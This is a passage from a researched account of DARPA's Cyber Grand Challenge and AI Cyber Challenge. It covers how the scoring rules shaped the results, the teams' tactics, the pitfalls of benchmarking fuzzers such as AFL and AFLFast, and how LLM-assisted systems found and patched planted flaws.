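Team Shellphish made a harsher estimate by assuming that a set was exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it. A competitor that did nothing would then have scored 255,678 and still placed third, 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. Shellphish also doubted that patches had kept many attacks out of the data, since Mayhem had patched only 10 programs. The result seems fairly solid, though a few missing attacks could put Mechanical Phish ahead.

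Despite this, fuzyll defended the design. He thought DARPA wanted systems that repair each flaw specifically, which requires understanding the flaw, and that a proof demonstrates this understanding. Because the organisers launched no attacks, only a system with both a patch and a proof could score well consistently. He attributed the idle machine's high score to a hard problem and unfinished systems rather than to the game's design.

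He has a point about the baseline, which was not fixed in advance. If the contestants had exploited every set in every round, doing nothing would have earned 142,200. But his defence doesn't help with measuring patches. No attack ever succeeded on 62 of the 82 sets, so we can't tell from the scores whether the patches there would have stopped a working attack. Price and colleagues concede that using the challenge authors' attacks in the final might have shown the systems' patching ability better.

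Mayhem also earned most of its score passively. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it led the idle machine by 11,927 points at the end of round 37. It did not outscore the idle machine in any of the 58 rounds after that, but lost only 385 points of its lead.

Mayhem's builders told Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, that they first noticed a problem when their system stopped sending network traffic. They asked DARPA to restart it. DARPA found no fault in its own equipment and refused, because the contest was supposed to test full autonomy. The builders never found the cause. Their best theory was that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so it fell behind and submitted work for rounds that had already ended. They assumed they had lost, and only later worked out that a machine that did nothing still collected points. Alex Rebert, the team captain, attributed the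 win to a strong start and an "artifact of the scoring system".

### When a patch was worth a round of downtime

A team that wanted to patch had to guess how often its rivals would attack. Replacing a program that rivals never exploited lost the team 200 points, but a good patch for one they did exploit saved 100 points in every later round.

A system that patched all 82 sets perfectly, once each, before anyone attacked them would have lost about 16,400 points to downtime and finished with roughly 268,000. That is only 9,500 more than an idle machine, and less than Mayhem. Perfect defence was therefore worth less than the lead Mayhem had built by round 37.

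Mechanical Phish came closest to this strategy, but its patches were worse. About 70% of the programs in the qualifier had crashed, and Team Shellphish expected contestants to exploit a similar share in the final, so it decided to patch everything. The system produced patches for 78 sets, but it had to withdraw 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it down too much. A timing error also made it send some patches more than once. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, a page from the official archive, shows Mechanical Phish replacing programs in seven different sets in a single round. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime.

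Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recalculated the result for other patching strategies. If Mechanical Phish had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched a program only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506 and won. They note that these calculations were made in hindsight, and Mayhem would surely have scored more if it had kept running. But the recalculations change only the patching strategy and assume that Mechanical Phish was just as good at finding flaws, exploiting them and repairing programs. With the same technology, it could have finished first instead of third if its team had guessed differently about its six opponents.

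### Seven systems by points and by exploits

The table combines the official scores with Team Shellphish's count of successful attacks. A flag here is one successful attack on one rival in one round.

| System | Points | Compared with doing nothing | Sets it exploited | Flags captured | Sets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
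| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenge sets, captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest sets, but a machine that did nothing would have outscored it. Mayhem, the winner, ranked sixth of seven by flags captured. Xandra exploited only four sets but captured more flags from them than Mayhem did from eleven. GrammaTech says that when Xandra found an exploit, it found it quickly, and an early exploit can score in more rounds before rivals patch. In *Xandra*, Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) rank the machine first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation.

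The order of finish is best read as a measure of how well each complete system played this game on one day. Reliability and strategy counted for as much as hacking. The last system finished only 12.5% behind the first, and a single software error could change a score by thousands of points. DARPA ran the final only once, so nobody knows how a repeat would have changed the order. It never held a second Cyber Grand Challenge, and its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, began in 2023.

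Even the figure of 20 sets out of 82 probably understates what the systems could do. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. A check accidentally left in the code made it skip every set with more than one program, and the team never found the scheduling faults that caused some of the other failures. Its method also had much the same weakness that Heelan saw in all exploit generators of the time. It could not go back and prepare a program's memory, so it could succeed only if the fuzzer's crash had happened under the right conditions.

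The scores also did not reflect the most impressive single result. One of the programs contained a version of an old flaw in the Sendmail mail server that researchers had studied because automatic tools could not find it. A contestant found and proved it. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that this was "a huge thing", but the formula gave it no more points than the easiest overflow. In a statement on the night, DARPA (2016) described the contest's main goal as "clear proof of principle", and one such exploit is better evidence of that than the order of finish.

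### How teams played the rules

The organisers had tried to prevent tricks, but they recorded several. Sending an attack carried no penalty, so some teams sent one at every opportunity, whether or not it worked. This gave their rivals more traffic to analyse and made the real attacks harder to spot. It backfired at least twice, when one team's system replaced a working attack with a random guess that failed. ForAllSecure sent crash inputs that it could not turn into exploits, hoping that rival systems would react by patching and lose a round.

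One team's attacks first captured the flag and then kept the victim's processor busy, which could slow other services on the same machine and lower their availability scores. The organisers had limited the number of attacks per round to prevent teams from flooding each other, but had not foreseen this tactic. They did not determine whether it affected the result.

Teams also used their patches against rivals, since everyone could download them. One team put a decoy in most of its patches, an obvious flaw that looked exploitable under analysis but that no attack could reach on the contest's hardware. Several systems sent useless attacks against it. Multiple teams, including Shellphish, hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, but no rival was found running any of those programs during the final. Shellphish also made its patches freeze a common analysis tool, which froze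 the organisers' display in the final. Because other teams' patches might contain similar traps, Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on them. The organisers had published the patches partly so that contestants could find mistakes in them, but they saw no evidence that anyone exploited one.

The availability term was meant to encourage specific repairs, because general mitigations tend to use more time and memory. But some programs were so small that one extra page of memory could bring the score to zero. To leave some slack, the organisers padded every program with an unnecessary PDF file and code that read through it at the start. Teams noticed this in practice sessions, removed the padding, and used the freed memory and processor time for general mitigations. Many patched programs used less of both than the originals.

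Price and colleagues advise designers to test a scoring rule on simple imaginary teams, such as one that only attacks and one that does nothing. This is good advice, but the formula alone would not have revealed the problem with the final, because the score for doing nothing is 2 or 1 depending on how often rivals succeed. That was hard to predict. Even Team Shellphish, which knew the field well, was wrong by a factor of almost three about the share of sets that contestants would exploit.

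The organizers also regret not clearly defining what they measured. They relied on practice sessions instead, and some teams drew the wrong conclusions from them. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add that secrecy suits a contest between people, who can adapt once play begins, but the automated systems in this contest had no way to get the rules clarified.

Finally, the organisers regret scoring elapsed time, which they had included to catch teams that moved heavy computation into network filters. Elapsed time varied so much between identical runs that they had to move their whole infrastructure to another operating system to get repeatable results. Most teams then avoided filters altogether, some because they could not predict the penalty.

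### From contest programs to zlib

In August 2016, Trail of Bits tried its system on ordinary software, auditing zlib, a compression library used in a vast number of programs. Goodman and Dinaburg believe this was the first paid automatic security audit. The company rebuilt zlib to run on DECREE instead of adapting the system to Linux. The rebuild required the source code and a fair amount of manual work, and the company also had to write small programs to call the library's functions before the automatic part could begin.

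The system found no memory errors. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this of such a well-examined library, and concluded that the code they had assessed was highly unlikely to contain any. Their coverage figures justify more caution, because the test inputs reached only 44% of the lines in the main compression file, compared with 98% in one file where people had found flaws before. Unlike in the contest, nobody could tell whether the code contained any memory errors.

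### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture the flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. The conference's organisers had adopted DECREE and the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that a machine could take part. Walker said in DARPA's announcement (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem came last of 15 teams. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) gives it 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, PPP. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many points during the contest. But the small gap in final scores is only weak evidence that it was nearly as good as those teams, because if the scoring resembled that of the Cyber Grand Challenge final, a good part of every team's total came from keeping programs running.

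The comparison between Mayhem and the human teams was unfair in both directions. Mayhem's builders told Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, that DEF CON used about a dozen very hard programs, while the final had used many more that were mostly easy or medium. The traffic recordings also had the sender and receiver swapped. The human teams noticed and corrected for this, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the recordings until Rebert spent a night fixing the problem, after which it found a few more crashes. The rules allowed such help, so Mayhem's result was not purely a machine's.

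Mayhem also produced at least one exploit that surprised the winning team, PPP, which included two of Mayhem's builders. PPP had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. The flaw could crash the program, but the players thought turning it into anything more would be very tedious. While one of them was still working on it, Mayhem attacked PPP with a working exploit for the same flaw. The exploit used the stray byte to make the program restore the wrong variables, which opened a second way to attack it.

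Shellphish had qualified for DEF CON as a human team and brought Mechanical Phish to help. The system used the players' interactions with each program as seeds for its fuzzer, which let it reach code it could not have reached alone. The combined team came tenth, and Mechanical Phish produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the team found.

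## How fuzzers were benchmarked and what they found in real software

AFL, the fuzzer that did most of Mechanical Phish's searching, is open source, and many researchers published methods that they said beat it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing, most published since 2016, and found a problem with the experiments in every one.

They argue that a sound comparison needs a baseline fuzzer, a representative set of programs, a good measure of success, sensible settings, and enough repeated runs for a statistical test. Seventeen of the papers didn't report the number of runs, which was probably one. Of the fifteen that repeated their runs, twelve didn't report how much the results varied.

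### Two fuzzers that kept changing places

To see whether this mattered, the team used more than 50,000 hours of processor time, mostly comparing AFL with AFLFast, a variant with a different way of choosing which stored input to work on next. Over 30 runs each on nm, a tool that lists the names inside compiled programs, AFL found a median of 448 crashing inputs and AFLFast found a median of 1,239. Comparing a single run of each could have given the opposite result, because one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800.

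Averages can also mislead. On an image converter, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL a median of 39, but results varied so much between runs that the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even with thirty 24-hour runs.

The seeds and the length of the run also changed the result. The table gives median crash counts. The last column uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and calculates how often chance alone would separate them at least this clearly.

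| Program and seed | Hours | AFL | AFLFast | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm, empty file | 24 | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
| nm, one small compiled program | 24 | 23 | 24 | No |
| nm, three sampled files | 6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| nm, three sampled files | 24 | 14 | 8 | Yes |
| FFmpeg, empty file | 24 | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |

With the three sampled files, the results significantly favoured AFLFast after six hours but AFL by the next day. Seven of the 32 papers used runs of five or six hours.

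The choice of seed could even change whether a basic feature of AFL seemed to help. On the video library FFmpeg, AFL with its coverage tracking switched off found no crashes when it started from an empty file, while ordinary AFL found hundreds. When they started from a generated video, the version without tracking found 5,000 crashes and ordinary AFL found 102. Most papers gave few details about their seeds.

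### 57,142 crashes and nine fixes

All these figures count crashing inputs that AFL labels "unique", which roughly means that each took a new route through the program. One flaw can produce many unique crashes. If the badge printer handled names beginning with a vowel in a separate branch, an overlong name beginning with A and another beginning with B would count as two, even though the same missing check caused both.

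Klees and colleagues measured the effect on cxxfilt, a tool that makes the internal names in C++ programs readable. They built 812 versions from changes developers had made since the version they fuzzed, and ran all 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs on each. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they concluded that the change had fixed the flaw behind it. All but about a hundred of the inputs traced back to nine fixes. One fix accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two.

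Counting flaws instead of unique crashes also removed most of AFLFast's advantage on this program. Its lead in unique crashes had a *p*-value of 10^−10, so chance alone would almost never produce it. Its lead in flaws was slight, with a *p*-value of 0.066.

Another common method groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It produced 595 groups for the nine flaws, which is much better, but about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different flaws, so a researcher who kept one input per group could throw away the only evidence of a flaw. The 2014 Debian run used a similar method to count its 11,687 distinct bugs, so the true number may be much smaller.

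### Planted flaws that were too easy

Testers can avoid this guesswork if they know every flaw in advance. LAVA, a tool published in 2016, automatically plants flaws in code that execution can reach, and each flaw crashes the program on certain inputs. LAVA-M, a benchmark made with the tool, consists of four small Linux utilities. Three contain a few dozen planted flaws each, and the fourth contains more than 2,000. When a fuzzer triggers a flaw, the program prints that flaw's ID, so nobody has to sort the crashes afterwards.

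The counts were exact, but the flaws were all of one artificial kind. The LAVA paper acknowledged that much work remained to make them resemble real bugs. Klees and colleagues cite later experiments in which fairly simple techniques could find every flaw in LAVA-M because the flaws followed a simple pattern. A fuzzer could therefore get a perfect score by exploiting that pattern, without getting better at finding other kinds of flaws.

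Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study of how realistic LAVA-M or the Cyber Grand Challenge programs were. In *SoK*, a later review of the field, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) cited several papers for the view that LAVA-M's flaws are easy for fuzzers and don't correspond to real ones. Yet 26 of the 150 papers in their sample had used LAVA-M, more than any other benchmark.

Some researchers tried to plant better flaws. *FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a tool that looks for code resembling a typical bug fix and undoes it if program analysis shows that certain conditions hold. Görz (2022), in *How to Compare Fuzzers*, defends artificial flaws, arguing that they can be numerous and varied enough to prevent saturation, and that tests which miss them will miss real bugs too. Even if a fuzzer that misses artificial flaws will also miss real ones, finding the artificial flaws is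 little evidence that it will find real ones unless the two are alike. DARPA planted flaws again in its AI Cyber Challenge.

### Magma and the return of old bugs

Magma, a benchmark first released in 2020, uses real bugs. Its makers take a bug that developers have already fixed, work out which part of the fix to undo, and put the bug back into a recent version of the program. They also add a small check, called a canary, that records when the fuzzer reaches the bug. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separates three events that a crash count does not distinguish.

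On the badge printer, a fuzzer *reaches* the flaw when the program starts to copy a speaker's name. It *triggers* the flaw if the name is longer than 64 letters. It *detects* the flaw only if it notices that something went wrong, and a name of 65 letters might not cause a crash.

Fuzzers often reach a flaw without triggering it. When the team tested version 1.3 with three fuzzers for 24 hours, the fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 flaws and triggered 43. They executed the faulty code of the other 34 they reached without creating the conditions for a failure. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40 flaws, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

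Keeping real flaws in a benchmark takes maintenance, though. By 2025, changes to the programs had broken 57 of the 138 flaws in Magma's previous version, and the team had to retire 11 for good. Magma also contains only flaws that somebody has already found, so it can't measure whether a new fuzzer would find flaws that every tool and every reader has missed so far.

### Code coverage as a stand-in

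Counting new flaws in current software avoids that bias, but there may be very few. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, point out that a completely broken fuzzer would also find no bugs in a program. Researchers therefore often measure code coverage, which is how much of the program the fuzzer has run. Coverage gives a number for every program, many fuzzers record it anyway, and a fuzzer can't find a flaw in code it never runs. In the sample that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 77% of papers used coverage.

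Google's FuzzBench made such comparisons routine. Researchers submit a fuzzer, and the service runs it on programs that the programs' maintainers have prepared for fuzzing and supplied with seeds. It runs each trial on a separate machine, measures coverage every 15 minutes, and publishes a report with the data. It can also count bugs, but only by sorting the crashes after the runs.

Böhme and colleagues used FuzzBench to check whether comparing fuzzers by coverage gives the same result as comparing them by bugs found. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, which took about 13 years of processor time. Software sorted the resulting 341,595 bug reports into 409 groups, and two engineers reduced those to 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

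Coverage and bugs were very strongly correlated, at 0.91 on average, where 1 is perfect. But both totals can only rise during a run, so they will tend to rise together for a good fuzzer and a bad one alike. Someone choosing between fuzzers needs to know whether the two measures put them in the same order. For *n* fuzzers, the usual measure of agreement is

agreement = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

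where *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With four fuzzers, swapping the top two gives 0.8. Böhme and colleagues got 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, coverage and bugs usually picked different winners on 10% to 20% of programs.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this disagreement, which had seemed a reason to distrust coverage, comes from the bug counts. The team, which included Böhme, repeatedly split the benchmark programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and averaged the agreement between the two rankings.

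| How the team ranked the fuzzers on the two halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| By coverage on both | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs on both | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage on one and bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage was a better predictor than bug counts of which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. On Magma, which has more bugs to find per program, the two predicted about equally well. This is a fairly good defence of coverage, although 0.63 still leaves a lot of disagreement. With only one program in each half, agreement between bug counts on FuzzBench fell to 0.07, so the ranking on one program was almost no help in predicting the ranking on another. The median paper in the 2018 review used seven real programs.

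The choice of programs in a benchmark can favour one fuzzer, and more runs on the same programs won't correct that bias. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, 2022) found that AFL's ranking would improve if a benchmark had larger programs, or seeds that covered more code from the start.

### What changed after 2018

Klees and colleagues recommended many trials, statistical tests, several kinds of seed, runs of at least 24 hours and counts of known bugs. Schloegel and colleagues checked how far researchers had followed such advice in 150 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. More than half of the papers included at least one 24-hour experiment, but 63% used no statistical test and 73% reported no measure of uncertainty.

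Some of the statistical tests that researchers did use had little chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches in three runs, and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is obviously better, but the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the results. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in two of them every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups completely 10% of the time, so no result from three runs each can pass a 5% threshold. With four runs each, only complete separation can. Twenty-two of the papers used this test with five runs or fewer.

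The team also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. The reasons varied:

- MemLock, which looks for flaws that exhaust memory, found the claimed crashes in one program only when the tester lowered the program's memory limit for function calls. The paper had not mentioned this limit. On three programs where the team traced crashes to their causes, MemLock had far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs to AFL's four.
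- FuzzJIT's paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage of browser engines than an existing fuzzer. The team measured 2% to 12% less, possibly because the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival.
- DARWIN, whose paper won an award, adapts its choice of changes to each program by an evolutionary method. When the team replaced that method with random choices, coverage did not differ significantly.
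- FishFuzz covered 8.44% more than a rival on one program, but the measurement included extra checking code that only FishFuzz tried to explore. With a neutral measurement the lead was 1.69%.

Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so the failure of all eight doesn't mean that most fuzzing research would fail. Several of these papers had passed a conference's check of their code, but those checks often established only that the code was available and ran, not that the comparison was fair.

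### What the next flaw costs

Small differences in bug counts are also hard to interpret because each further flaw tends to take much more computing power to find than the last. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied almost 300 programs and found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but the number of machines must grow exponentially for the number of new flaws found in the same time to grow linearly.

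They explain this with a simple model. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*],

which is the pass@*k* formula added up over all flaws. Suppose a program has six flaws. One input in 10,000 triggers the easiest, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before. A machine that tries a million inputs a day can expect to find 2.7 flaws in a day. Ten machines can expect 3.7, and a hundred can expect 4.7. Each extra flaw costs ten times as much computing as the previous one, yet ten machines need only 2.4 hours to match what one machine finds in a day.

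The exact amount of computing needed to find more flaws depends on how rare they are, but the cxxfilt experiment shows that the differences can be enormous. A fuzzer ten times as efficient as another might find only one more flaw, which is easily lost in the variation between runs. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the timing of smaller experiments. They assumed that machines share discoveries instantly, so the amount of computing needed in practice would be higher.

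This is mildly good news for defenders. In their example, Google uses a hundred times its usual number of machines for a month, finds five new critical flaws, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and a hundred times as many machines as Google used that month would then find at most five more.

### From bug totals to exploits

Fuzzing has still found many bugs. Böhme and Falk reported in 2020 that Google, using more than 25,000 machines, had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for such projects, covered more than 1,200 of them by 2024, according to Schloegel and colleagues. Newly added projects probably still have flaws that are easy to find, so the total number of bugs found can keep rising quickly even as each further flaw in a well-fuzzed program takes more fuzzing to find.

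Many of the bugs in such totals are of no use to an attacker. Fuzzers usually run programs with added checks that stop the program at any memory error, including errors that would do no visible harm in ordinary use. Other bugs are in code that attackers can't reach. Schloegel and colleagues found that maintainers tend to ignore memory leaks in tools such as assemblers, which don't run continuously or face outside attackers. The same cautions apply to reports from syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels such as Linux, where triggering a crash may require access that an attacker doesn't have.

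Even CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, are weak evidence that a fuzzer found real vulnerabilities. Researchers often report how many their fuzzer has earned. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had acknowledged 43% as valid and ignored 20%, 11% were invalid, and the details of the other 26% were still not public. In one case, six CVEs referred to a single bug that the maintainers had never acknowledged.

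An attacker who has found a valid flaw still has most of the work to do. Virus Bulletin's *Fuzzing everything in 2014 for 0-day vulnerability disclosure* (2014) describes a good fuzzing system as necessary for producing crashes but not enough to find exploitable vulnerabilities. The Debian run produced confirmed exploits for only about 1% of its distinct bugs. Some later tests of language models also count a reproduced crash as success, so their scores need the same caution.

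## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems. DARPA accepted a reproducible crash as proof of a flaw and gave three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving one. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in the summer of 2025. All seven finalists' systems combined fuzzers with language models, and one also used symbolic execution. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, using their source code and the official records. The group included members of the winning and fourth-placed teams and employees of a company that helped run the contest.

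### Planted flaws in real projects

The organisers took 24 open-source projects written in C or Java and planted 63 flaws, though not in every project. The projects included the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and Wireshark had 4.9 million. Most of the flaws were handmade imitations of real past flaws, so that a language model could not just remember the answer. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's maintainer, describes the aim as giving teams "actual and perhaps even realistic flaws to find".

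Each scored task came with at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to one part of the code. A harness for the badge printer would pass a file directly to the function that reads badges. The systems also had the source code, whereas the 2016 contestants had only compiled programs.

Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 were full scans, in which the system had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in a project. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system received a project and a recent change to it, and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long.

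The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Their internet access was limited to approved language models and whatever they needed to build the software, according to Team Atlanta's paper on its winning system, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

### How a submission scored

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of submission that could score.

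| Submission | Most points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | Reliably crash the program through a harness |
| Patch | 6 | Stop every known crash input for a flaw and pass the project's functional tests |
| Report assessment | 1 | Say correctly whether a warning from a code-checking tool describes a real flaw |
| Bundle | 7, or as low as −4 if wrong | Link the proof, patch and warning that concern the same flaw |

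The organisers tested each patch against their own crash inputs and those from all seven teams. A patch that stopped only its own team's input could therefore fail.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value over time. The guide multiplies their points by

½ + (time left) / (2 × full time),

which falls from 1 at the start to ½ at the deadline. It then multiplies the total for each task by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

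where *r* is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. Repeated proofs of the same flaw don't count against *r*, but surplus patches do.

Suppose a change to the badge printer adds speaker badges without a length check, and a system has six hours to find and fix the bug. After 1.5 hours it submits a crash input, which earns 2 × (½ + 4.5/12) = 1.75 points. After three hours it submits a working patch, which earns 6 × (½ + 3/12) = 4.5 points. It also submits a bundle linking the two, which earns half their combined value, or 3.125 points. All three submissions are correct, so the system keeps the full 9.375 points.

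If it had also sent six useless patches, only three of its nine submissions would have been correct, so the multiplier would have been 0.80 and the score 7.52. If its only patch had failed to stop the crash, the patch would have scored zero and the bundle would have subtracted 0.875 points. With one correct submission out of three, the system would have ended with 0.70 points, less than if it had sent only the crash input.

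The accuracy rule is otherwise lenient. A system that is right half the time loses only 6% of its points, compared with 50% for one that waits until the deadline to submit.

The guide also prohibited teams from comparing a task's code with the project's public version to find the organisers' changes. That comparison would have exposed many planted flaws without any security analysis. Teams also could not fix a memory error with shortcuts such as deleting every instruction that releases memory.

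### 54 flaws found and 43 repaired

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and repaired 15, by DARPA's count. Some of the apparent progress in repairs may come from a rule change, because the final dropped the semifinal's requirement that a system prove a flaw itself before its patch could score.

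The 54 is also a pooled figure, like the best of seven attempts. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, found 28 flaws and repaired 19. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that the fourth-placed team also found 28 but repaired 14. Six of that team's finds were real flaws that nobody had planted. Someone who ran only one of these systems should expect it to find about half as many flaws as the pooled figure.

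The table combines the official scoreboard, which program manager Andrew Carney presented at the award ceremony, with spending figures from Trail of Bits. It shows the points for proofs and patches before the accuracy multiplier is applied.

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Correct submissions | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 79.71 | 171.10 | 91% | $103,300 |
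| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 52.49 | 101.21 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.68 | 58.12 | 110.34 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 54.81 | 77.60 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | 47.94 | 54.31 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | 70.37 | 14.22 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 43% | $7,200 |

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Patches accounted for 42% of all points, proofs for 29%, bundles for 26% and report assessments for 3%, so the final ranking reflects repair more than finding flaws.

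DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task", which Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show to be one successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. At that rate, the total spending of $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes. But if all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled every planted flaw and judged every report, they would have had only about 1,400. The count behind the $152 average probably includes many repeated proofs of the same flaws.

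A more useful estimate is one team's spending divided by the number of flaws it found, which is about $1,400 per flaw for Trail of Bits and $2,700 for Fuzzing Brain. These figures include repairs but not the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist received $2 million.

### Systems that stopped working

A system that stopped working in this contest scored no more points, whereas Mayhem had kept scoring after it stopped working in 2016. Zhang and colleagues found no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third of the final's seven phases, or from Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta was ahead by late in the second phase but built most of its lead after that. Its system kept running to the end, and 16 of the 63 planted flaws appeared only in the third phase or later.

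The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but came sixth because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 crash inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every task based on POI, a Java library for office documents.

Some of the systems missed many flaws that a simple fuzzer could find, for equally mundane reasons. Wireshark has 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a machine's disk or memory. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that checked only once threw away valid proofs. In another project, some systems treated five planted flaws as one because they were in the same function and differed only by line number. Fuzzing researchers had tended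 to make the opposite mistake, counting one flaw many times.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Nobody entered such a system, so they extrapolated from laboratory tests, but the gap between 42-b3yond-6ug's proofs and its final rank makes the estimate plausible.

The accuracy multiplier decided who finished second. It lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points, and Theori missed second place by 8.7 points, which meant $1.5 million less in prize money. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse were the least accurate teams, and only their systems tried to patch flaws they had not managed to trigger. That may be partly a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came mostly in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because parallel processes submitted near-duplicates.

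### The same flaws without language models

A finalist typically searched for flaws in two ways at once. It ran fuzzers in parallel, often from seeds that a language model had written after reading the harness. In most systems, language-model agents also read the code, picked out suspicious places and tried to write inputs that would crash the program there. The agents usually wrote a short Python script to generate the input instead of writing it directly. Five of the seven systems passed the agents' failed attempts to the fuzzers, in case a small change would make one work.

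Mixing methods makes it hard to tell which one found a given flaw, and the teams' logs were incomplete. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a parallel fuzzer without a language model on the same planted flaws.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the plain fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer but found by a finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 5 | 7 |

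The fuzzer had some advantages. The researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs found it. The finalists had to divide their resources among as many as several dozen harnesses per project. But the finalists' column combines the results of seven systems with large budgets. The comparison shows which flaws a fuzzer can find under good conditions, but it is not a fair test of a fuzzer against a single finalist.

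The fuzzer found three quarters of the C flaws but only 17% of the Java flaws. Java programs often expect inputs with a strict structure, such as XML documents, and the fuzzer's seeds for these programs were worse. Several of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

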